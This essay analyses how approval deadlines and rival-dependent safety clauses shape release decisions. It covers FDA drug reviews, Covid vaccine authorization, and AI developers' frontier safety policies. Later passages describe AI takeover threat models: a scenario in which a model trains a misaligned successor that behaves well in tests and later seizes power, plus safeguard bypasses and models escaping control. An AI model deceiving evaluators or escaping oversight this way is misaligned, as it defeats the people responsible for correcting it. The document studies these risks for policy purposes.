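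The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending a letter that either lists what the company must fix or turns the drug down. As a result, approval often comes long after the deadline. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) studied 662 approved drugs in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*. Under the original 12-month goal, only 14 percent of the standard drugs had approval by month 12.

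The average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Approvals had been getting faster before the law too, and Berndt and colleagues estimate that the old trend alone would have brought the average down to 20.4 months. That leaves a little over six months of the ten-month drop to the law. The deadlines and the extra staff arrived together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The gain also did not last for every kind of drug. GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001, even though the deadline had become shorter.

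### Approvals bunch up just before the deadline

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008 to estimate the chance, in each month of review, that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped to a twelfth of that peak.

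Standard drugs offer a better test because their deadline moved. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after 1997. Before the law, they peaked in neither month. It is hard to explain this pattern without the deadline.

Reviewers who are short of time tend to cut back on the last steps, which at the FDA are wording the drug's label, including its warnings, and consulting outside experts. Staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing labels at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an expert committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved right at the deadline may have been the least likely of all, but only one of two versions of the analysis showed this clearly.

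### Were the last-minute drugs more dangerous?

A study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14 percent had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others.

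The FDA disputed the data, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported at the time. That July, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

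These percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had severe problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs. With so few, how researchers classify each one matters a good deal.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the company's experience, priority status, the year and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning, which would raise a 5 percent risk to about 15 percent. They had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, though the plausible range for that figure is about 1.5 to over 30. Safety alerts were also more common for these drugs, but companies were not significantly more likely to stop selling some dosages of them.

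The comparison group may be a weakness because it includes drugs that the FDA first sent back for more work. Those drugs may have turned out safer because they got a second review, not because they avoided a rushed decision. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and they report that the result held.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 study contains clear data errors and omits obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected for both. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had been arguing with Carpenter over this since 2008, so both sides already had a position on the question.

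Separate evidence makes it more plausible that haste has some effect. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Although no law sets these dates, drugs approved in the surges have more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths than drugs approved at other times.

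The evidence still supports the claim that deadlines cause approvals to bunch. The bunching may also have let through more dangerous drugs, which is plausible but not settled. Even if it did, as Carpenter and colleagues accept, the law may have done more good than harm because most drugs reached patients sooner. GAO found that 3.10 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after. The FDA said this was no real increase.

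These studies are about hurried reviewers and do not measure whether companies submitted weaker applications because they knew when an answer would come. Companies had some reason not to, because the FDA can refuse to review an application that is too incomplete, and a company that gets a list of faults instead of an approval has to resubmit and go through another review.

### One evidence requirement for every vaccine

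By the autumn of 2020, several companies were nearly level in the race for a Covid-19 vaccine and stood to gain a great deal from winning, and President Trump kept saying that a vaccine would be ready before the election on 3 November. Models of release races predict that developers rush most under conditions like these.

The companies were seeking emergency use authorization, which lets people use an unapproved product during a declared emergency. On 6 October the agency published FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). The guidance was not legally binding, but it told every company what to bring from its Phase III trial:

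- efficacy of at least 50 percent against a placebo, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30 percent
- a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, so that half the volunteers had been watched for that long
- at least a month of data on serious side effects in well over 3,000 vaccinated people
- about five or more severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse.

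Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine officials, explained the two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that side effects plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and examine them. The body's first antibodies peak within about four weeks, and a vaccine that relied on them alone might start to fail in the second month. Krause and Gruber therefore called two months the shortest period that would give some confidence in lasting protection. For full approval, the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data.

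The White House resisted the guidance because of its effect on timing. A 2022 report by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis concluded that the White House had blocked the guidance for several weeks. According to The Hill's *House panel details Trump pressure on FDA for discredited COVID treatment, vaccines*, Stephen Hahn, who ran the FDA at the time, told the subcommittee that the president's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had refused to sign off because of the two-month requirement. In GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), two administration officials gave a different account, saying that the document had only been going through review.

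The FDA got around the obstacle by including some of its advice to vaccine makers in briefing papers for a public meeting of its expert committee. It issued the guidance itself hours later, as RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes.

### What the requirement did to the dates

| Vaccine | Phase III began | Company applied | FDA authorized | Days in review |
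|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | July 2020 | 20 November 2020 | 11 December 2020 | 21 |
| Moderna | July 2020 | 30 November 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 18 |
| Johnson & Johnson | September 2020 | 4 February 2021 | 27 February 2021 | 23 |

The requirement made an authorization before the election very unlikely. Volunteers who joined Pfizer's trial when it began in late July would not have finished two months of follow-up until the second half of October, and most joined weeks after them.

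Pfizer announced strong early results on 9 November and applied 11 days later, once it had the safety data. The guidance could have delayed the application by less than 11 days, because Pfizer also needed time to prepare it. The delay could also have been longer, because the guidance called for companies to time their first look at the results so that the other evidence would be ready too, and Pfizer might otherwise have looked earlier.

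Money could speed up only some of this evidence. Pfizer expanded its trial from 30,000 to 44,000 people in September, according to Roll Call. A bigger trial reaches enough Covid-19 cases sooner, which brings forward the efficacy result. But it also moves the halfway volunteer from the 15,000th to the 22,000th, who joined later, so the median follow-up takes longer to reach two months. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose, so its two months started at the first injection. Roll Call reported that, before the guidance came out, the company already seemed to be planning for two months of follow-up.

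The companies still raced to recruit volunteers and build factories, but none of the three could get ahead by applying with too little evidence. The reviews had no statutory deadline but took only about three weeks, partly because the FDA had arranged to do much of the work beforehand. It asked companies to submit manufacturing data at least a month before applying and to notify it within 24 hours of any trial result they planned to rely on.

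The FDA also let Pfizer keep its lead. Releasing the first two vaccines together, as the SEC did with bitcoin funds, would have delayed Pfizer's doses by a week without making anyone safer.

Even this standard depended partly on what rivals had done. By law, the FDA can give emergency authorization only if there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. The first company to win full approval and make enough doses for everyone could therefore have prevented the rest from getting emergency authorization. But the agency still authorized Novavax's vaccine in July 2022, almost a year after fully approving Pfizer's. Krause and Gruber worried that once one vaccine was available, volunteers in other trials might not accept a placebo, which would make a better, later vaccine harder to test.

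A fixed standard also misses any risk that the required evidence cannot detect. If 3,000 vaccinated people have no case of some side effect, the trial can rule out only risks above roughly one in 1,000. In April 2021 American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare kind of blood clot in about 6.8 million doses, a risk too small for any trial of a practical size to measure.

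### What the companies' pledge added

On 8 September, four weeks before the guidance, the chief executives of nine companies signed a public pledge about their vaccines. Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* commits them to apply only after showing safety and efficacy in a Phase III study that meets the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. The signatories were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. CenterWatch's *Drugmakers Pledge Science over Speed in Vaccine Trials* reports that Trump had said a few days earlier that approval could come as early as October.

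The promise added little in formal terms. It set no penalty or minimum follow-up period, and it did not stop a company from applying with early results. The FDA had already published its efficacy threshold in June, and the leading companies were running Phase III trials.

The pledge was useful as insurance in case the FDA lowered its standard. If the White House had pushed the FDA into accepting a few weeks of data, each company might have applied for fear that a rival would apply and leave it behind, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. After the pledge, a company that did this would have broken its word in front of customers who were already nervous about vaccines. Nobody can say whether that would have been enough to stop the companies from applying, because the FDA did not lower its standard.

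The nine companies also had a selfish reason to keep it, because a vaccine that harmed people could have put the public off all their products. This incentive is weaker for AI developers, since the people harmed by misuse may not be their customers.

### Sputnik V and the race between countries

Russia registered its vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, after testing it on 76 volunteers and before starting the large trial. This let Russia announce the world's first registered Covid-19 vaccine four months before the FDA authorized Pfizer's. Sputnik V's backers named it after the first satellite, likening the race for a vaccine to the space race.

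Interim results from the large trial, published in February 2021, put the Russian vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, although outside scientists questioned some of the data. The vaccine may well have worked, but no one could have known that when Russia registered it, and a worse vaccine would have been registered just as easily.

The FDA's standard applied only to companies that wanted to sell in the United States, and the nine signatories could not bind anyone in Russia. Yet Russia's registration of Sputnik V did not lead the FDA to lower its standard, and two months later the agency asked for more evidence. One reason may be that Russia's lead did little harm to American companies at home, where nobody could sell Sputnik V without the FDA's permission.

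AI models don't pass through customs, so a foreign developer that faces a weaker review, or none, can offer its model to American users online the day it is released. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Unlike Pfizer, American AI developers held to a strict standard would lose customers while they waited for approval, and they would have a stronger case for loosening the standard.

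### A 30-day window for AI models

The 30-day access window in the American order resembles a drug deadline, except that the government doesn't have to reach a verdict and can't refuse approval. This matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to test its model before handing it over.

Suppose proper safety testing takes 60 days and two developers finish their models on the same day. One tests its model before submitting it for approval, while the other submits its model immediately without testing it.

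| Rule | Tests first | Submits at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model goes out after 30 days, whatever the evidence | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Officials must answer within 30 days and can refuse | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| The 30-day review starts only when the evidence is complete | Day 90 | Day 90 |

In the second row, officials refuse the untested model on day 30. Its developer then does the 60 days of testing it skipped and waits another 30 days for a new decision. When officials have real power to refuse, as the FDA does, a fixed deadline can set back a developer that skips testing instead of giving it a two-month lead.

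The second row assumes that officials can tell a tested model from an untested one. If they pass the untested model by mistake more than one time in three, the developer that submits at once gets to market sooner on average, even though a refusal delays it by a month. At one time in two, it gets there on day 75 on average. Poor official tests can therefore make the clock favor submitting at once, when it would otherwise favor testing first.

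AI safety tests are probably less reliable than vaccine trials. A trial compares tens of thousands of vaccinated people with others who got a placebo, and counts how many people in each group have an outcome the company named in advance. An AI safety test mostly shows that some capable people tried to make the model do harm and failed in the time they had. Claude Fable 5 passed its developer's checks before outsiders found the bypass.

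A limited preview is the closest equivalent to the vaccines' follow-up period, but it is a weak substitute. Even if none of the roughly 20 partners that first received GPT-5.6 had run into a serious problem, the rate among similar organizations could still be one in seven. The preview was also limited to trusted partners, so it left out the attackers officials worry about.

If officials come to treat day 30 as a deadline, the FDA's experience suggests that they will finish many reviews in the last few days and skimp on the final steps. For an AI model, a final step might be to check that a repaired safeguard works. Anthropic's first repairs in June, for example, did not work. Officials could protect that step by stopping the clock while a developer makes repairs, much as the FDA does after sending a company its list of faults.

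Officials could also start early, as the vaccine reviewers did. A developer could give them its test plans, along with results from earlier versions of the model, a month before submission, so that they spent the 30 days checking evidence instead of working out what to ask for.

A published standard would still be harder to write than the FDA's was. Officials could require that outside experts spend, say, 2,000 hours trying to bypass a model's safeguards without serious success. But a developer could get through those hours in a week by hiring 50 people, whereas two months of follow-up takes two months however rich the company is. The requirement would cost money but hardly slow a wealthy developer, and whether it made the model safer would depend on how skilled the testers were.

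## AI safety rules that depend on what rivals have released

The FDA kept its standard for vaccines after Russia registered Sputnik V early. Some AI developers, by contrast, have safety policies that let them weaken a precaution or end a delay because of what a competitor has built or released. The developers write these policies and can revise them. A government that copied the clauses about competitors into law would create a rival-linked gate, an approval rule that depends on what rivals have done.

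### OpenAI's exception for a rival's dangerous release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

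The exception applies if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

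Suppose OpenAI and a rival both finish dangerous models on 1 June, and proper safeguards take three months to build. The rival releases its model at once without them. If OpenAI keeps to its usual standard, it releases on 1 September. If it instead uses the exception, spending June confirming what the rival did and July finishing weaker safeguards, it releases on 1 August. The exception cuts the rival's lead from three months to two. That slightly reduces the advantage of skipping safeguards, but it exposes the public to two poorly protected models instead of one.

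The exception can also affect OpenAI's plans before anyone releases a model. If OpenAI expects a rival to launch a poorly protected model soon, it has less reason to start building expensive safeguards. Waiting would be risky, though, because the rival might have good safeguards, and OpenAI would then be three months behind.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI through an ordinary review. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Among other things, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The three conditions do not cover this part of the review, so a competitor's launch could change the outcome of a close decision without any special announcement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may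 shorten or redact them.

### Would a second dangerous model add much risk?

The usual defence of such clauses is that attackers who can already use one dangerous model gain little from another. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the risk a model adds to some baseline marginal risk, as distinct from absolute risk, which is the total. GovAI considers it generally sensible to use a baseline in which attackers have no AI. More recently, some companies have started comparing their models with competitors' models, and let themselves weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

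How much risk a second model adds depends on whether the same tricks work on both. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past the safeguards on a rival's model and a 1 percent chance with OpenAI's. OpenAI then lowers its safeguards until they are only slightly better than the rival's, raising the attacker's chance with OpenAI's model to 18 percent. If every trick that works on OpenAI's model also works on the rival's, the attacker's overall chance stays at 20 percent. But if success with one model is independent of success with the other, an attacker who tries both now has a 34 percent chance of succeeding with at least one, up from 21 percent.

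The defence is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights and users can remove the safeguards. Attackers using that model already succeed nearly every time, so OpenAI's safeguards make little difference to them.

The argument for relaxing safeguards once a rival has released a similar model is much weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one model that will help, but a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous regardless of what other models do, so each additional one adds to the risk. OpenAI's exception nevertheless covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as weapons and cyberattacks, even though its framework treats self-improvement partly as a threat to human control.

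Looking only at each model's marginal risk can also hide a large total risk. If five developers release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, because attackers would switch to the other four. But if all five withdrew their models, most of the danger would disappear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring the company to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

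Another defence is that a developer may achieve nothing by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is a reason not to stop completely, but it does not justify weakening a safeguard that delays a release by only a few days. In Gan's model, one lab that slowed down alone still achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would.

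### Could a chain of releases lower the standard step by step?

Two developers that both followed OpenAI's conditions could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 99 percent of test attacks and its rival's stop 80 percent. The conditions would let the first developer weaken its safeguards until they stop 81 percent, just above its rival's. The rival could not then cite this to weaken its own, because the first developer's safeguards would still be stronger.

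A third developer can cause another round of weakening safeguards. If it releases a comparable model that stops only 50 percent of attacks, the other two may lower theirs to 51 percent. The standard is then just above that of the least careful developer, which may not have signed any policy. If that developer publishes a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, the others need almost no safeguards to stay "more protective."

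OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. Small increases can also add up. Ten adjustments that each raised the risk by 2 percent might look harmless individually, but together they would raise it by 22 percent. The company could avoid this by comparing the risk after each adjustment with the risk before the first one.

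OpenAI and Anthropic already measure what a model can do against fixed baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon more than the tools available in 2021 did. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's launch can change the safeguards that OpenAI requires, but it cannot change either baseline year.

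Adjustments may also be hard to undo. Suppose OpenAI relaxed its standard because a rival had released a poorly safeguarded model. A government could then force that model offline, as Anthropic had to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Attackers would lose their easy alternative, but OpenAI's exception does not commit it to restoring its old safeguards.

### Anthropic's duty to wait while it leads

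Until February 2026, Anthropic had a simpler rule. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

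Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The first group includes keeping up its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

People disagree about the extent to which Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions mentioned revising it if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if no one else did, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. If the post is right about the earlier versions, the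 old rule also depended on rivals, but less visibly.

An appendix to the new policy sets out when competitors affect Anthropic's duty to delay. It concerns "highly capable" models, which cross a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly in large part because of such automation. The table shows how the appendix works in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

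| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close, with strong evidence that all have contained the risk | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their safety |
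| Competitors are close, and at least one has not contained the risk | No |
| Nobody outside knows how close or how careful the competitors are | No |

Suppose Anthropic builds such a model on 1 January and needs until 1 September to show that it is safe. Its nearest rival will probably have a similar model on 1 July. The policy does not define a "significant lead", but say it means three months. Anthropic's duty to wait then ends around 1 April, five months before its safety case is ready. If the rival speeds up and expects to finish on 1 May, the duty ends around 1 February.

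A rival can stop the duty from applying without releasing anything, either by getting closer or by convincing Anthropic that it has. The duty applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, so a rival that keeps its progress secret can also stop it from applying. Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it has a commercial reason to believe that rivals are close.

Unlike the American reviews, this duty applies to development as well as release. It also makes a long lead less valuable, since Anthropic would have to spend much of it waiting if its safety case was weak. That should encourage the company to do its safety work early. But the effect disappears when a careless rival is almost level, which is when models of release races predict that developers will rush most.

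The rule for careful competitors is just as fragile. If nine rivals have strong safety measures and a tenth does not, Anthropic no longer has to match the nine. If every developer adopted the same rule, one careless newcomer could release them all from the requirement. Either all of them would be careful or none would, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may pace or race depending on what they expect of each other.

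Anthropic remains free to delay in other cases. It clarified in April 2026 that it may pause whenever it considers this appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Rivals cannot plan around this discretion as they could around a firm commitment.

Under one provision, a rival's progress on safety can instead raise Anthropic's obligations. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though this does not necessarily mean delaying a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a wider version of this as a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks it works best when the most careful company leads, but admits that being ahead also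 speeds up the field.

### What Anthropic must disclose

Anthropic attaches different conditions to marginal-risk arguments than OpenAI does. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months. If the company considers the absolute risk from the industry's models high, but defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, the report must compare its models and precautions with those of competitors. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

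If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. OpenAI's exception requires no such vote, but it does require OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it is responding to. Anthropic's procedure sets no such minimum.

Public notice is less useful if outsiders can't check it. Anthropic may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, and a comparison with competitors is likely to contain some. When a report covers highly capable models and the redactions hide information that matters to the overall assessment, at least one outside reviewer must see the full evidence and publish an opinion. For less capable models, an outside review is required only if the trust asks for one. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*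 that the trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report, which discussed both absolute and marginal risk.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a broader reservation: the company's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The framework treats some precautions as recommendations to the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers take them. A competitor could therefore weaken Google DeepMind's commitment by having no comparable policy, even if it had released nothing dangerous. If two developers took this position, each could wait for the other to adopt the measures first.

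The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses comparisons more cautiously. Developers that sign it must normally have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models. They can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the code's risk process with an acceptable result or have reached the market before the code was published. The developer must also have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

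OpenAI's policy allows weaker safeguards after a rival releases a poorly protected model. The European code allows a lighter check only on the basis of a model whose risks appear acceptable, so a competitor's dangerous launch should not reduce the next developer's obligations under the code.

The code also requires a developer to know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards. Developers know this much about their own earlier models but rarely about a competitor's, so most comparisons will probably be between two models from the same company. The order in which different companies release their models should therefore matter little.

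The lighter treatment mainly helps developers behind the frontier. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. A model that advances the frontier does not qualify and needs the outside evaluators. If a developer compares each new model with the previous one, several negligible differences could add up to a significant one. Comparing every new model with the same original model would prevent this.

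OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its obligations under the code and Californian law. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough protection, and this rule makes no exception for a rival's release. The framework uses the same 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons as the Preparedness Framework. A competitor's launch might therefore relax OpenAI's voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations.

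### Has a developer used one of these clauses?

It is unclear whether any developer has formally relied on a competitor's release to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using its exception, which should make any use visible, but the ordinary review of baseline risk requires no such acknowledgement. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

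Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other companies' models in June was about how dangerous the reported bypass was, and the company later strengthened the model's safeguards. The comparison is therefore not an example of a safety rule that depends on what rivals have released.

In November, Anthropic came closer to triggering its own duty to delay. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's threshold for automated research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not specify which models or when it expected them.

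If a highly capable model is imminent, that declaration may satisfy half of the rule for a developer in the lead. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence would be hard to find, since OpenAI had a model roughly as capable as Mythos ready within weeks of Anthropic's in June. Amodei presented Anthropic's actions that month, which included delaying a training run, as voluntary first steps towards proposed legislation.

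The threshold is open to dispute. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unredacted report that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. If specialists with access to the private data can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold, that company will find it even harder to judge whether a competitor has.

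### Testing AI models like aircraft

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposes a standard that would not depend on what rivals release. It compares frontier models to cars, drugs and especially aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they can carry passengers. Qualified third parties would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

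The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's full proposal, developers that broke the rules would pay penalties linked to their worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations.

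The proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds stay the same whatever competitors do. A smaller company with $400 million in AI revenue and $800 million in research spending could still release a model as capable as the leader's without the tests. Larger developers might then argue that stopping their own models would achieve nothing.

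Aviation regulators would not certify an unsafe aircraft because a competitor's unsafe aircraft was already flying, since each aircraft endangers its own passengers. The comparison works well for models that might escape human control, but less well for misuse, because blocking one model does little good if attackers can use another that is just as dangerous. A law, unlike a single company's policy, can partly solve this by blocking the other model too, but it would not stop the use of foreign models with published weights.

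Even under a law modelled on the FAA, a competitor's earlier release could make a model's review less demanding if officials counted only the risk the model added beyond that of models already released. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses partly takes this approach.

### Pausing together

An earlier proposal would increase caution by making developers' duties depend on their rivals' test results. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research and development. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. All of them would resume once they had studied the danger and taken adequate precautions.

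Suppose the leader's model fails a test on 1 June and takes three months to fix, while a follower has a safe model ready on 1 July. Under Amodei's proposal, the follower can launch in July and overtake the leader. Under a coordinated pause that covers both models, neither can launch before September. The leader therefore has less reason to hide the failed test, but the follower loses two months because the leader's model failed. A follower working on something the pause doesn't cover could use the time to catch up.

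Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to organize pauses: voluntarily under public pressure, through an agreement that developers sign, through an auditor they all hire, or by legal requirement. An agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law. Leaving the decision to a government, as Amodei's proposal does, avoids that risk.

By November, Amodei wanted legislation to govern the pace of development too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that keeps risk assessments and outside testing and adds evaluators who work inside the companies. It also calls for speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, a process that could finish inside a company before any model reached a release review.

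## What a release gate leaves running

Officials can review a model for release only once it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it to build the next one. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes. The public had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of a later Mythos model. No government ordered that 105-day wait, which was more than five times as long as either of the June restrictions.

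An unreleased AI model can do research on its replacement, unlike an unapproved drug. A release gate that stops only public use lets that research continue.

### Why delaying release alone may not help

In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Notes set out the main argument against delaying public release on its own. Its author is mostly worried about an AI system that seizes power, either for goals no human has or on behalf of a few people. The process has three steps, which repeat:

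1. A company starts using a new model internally, including for AI research.
2. That research produces a more capable model.
3. The company releases the new model. If it is able and inclined to take over, it does. If not, the company puts it to work on research too.

The disaster happens at the third step, but the released model's goals depend on the model that did the research in the first step. If that earlier model had bad goals, it could have passed them on. Testing the successor just before release might not reveal this, because by then it may be capable enough to behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Thieves might also steal the successor and release it themselves.

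The author illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates research at the leading company in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that does not share its makers' goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendants first kill people in 2030, when a review would be years too late.

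The author also argues that delay does harm beyond concentrating power in the few people who can use the model. While a model stays private, outsiders cannot study it or use it for safety research, and the public may not notice how fast AI is improving. The author thinks a limited release to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public one.

The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. It shows that a release review is not enough, but a government could require one review before internal use and another before release. Whether the delay itself does harm depends on its length. Outsiders learned almost as much about GPT-5.6 by getting it on 9 July as they would have by getting it on 26 June, but a gap of many months could leave them badly out of date.

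The author accepts that delay can reduce misuse at first, but is less sure about its effect over one to five years, because people who have lived with a series of slightly better models will be better prepared than people who face one large jump. Developers could try to keep public models permanently behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers, but this would take a lot of discipline, and a single early release could cause the jump.

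The author thinks the biggest drawback of releasing a model may be that rivals can use it. They can have it do their research, or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Both speed up the field and shrink the leader's lead. Anthropic has begun trying to block customers from using its models for frontier AI research. The author tentatively concludes that the benefits of release outweigh the drawbacks, but that delaying release might be worthwhile as a political step towards delaying development.

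### A two-month hold with research still going on

The size of the problem depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Specialists disagree about Anthropic's August estimate of the overall acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people changing their forecasts as a result. Neither Anthropic's nor METR's estimate separates the effect of Mythos from that of other models.

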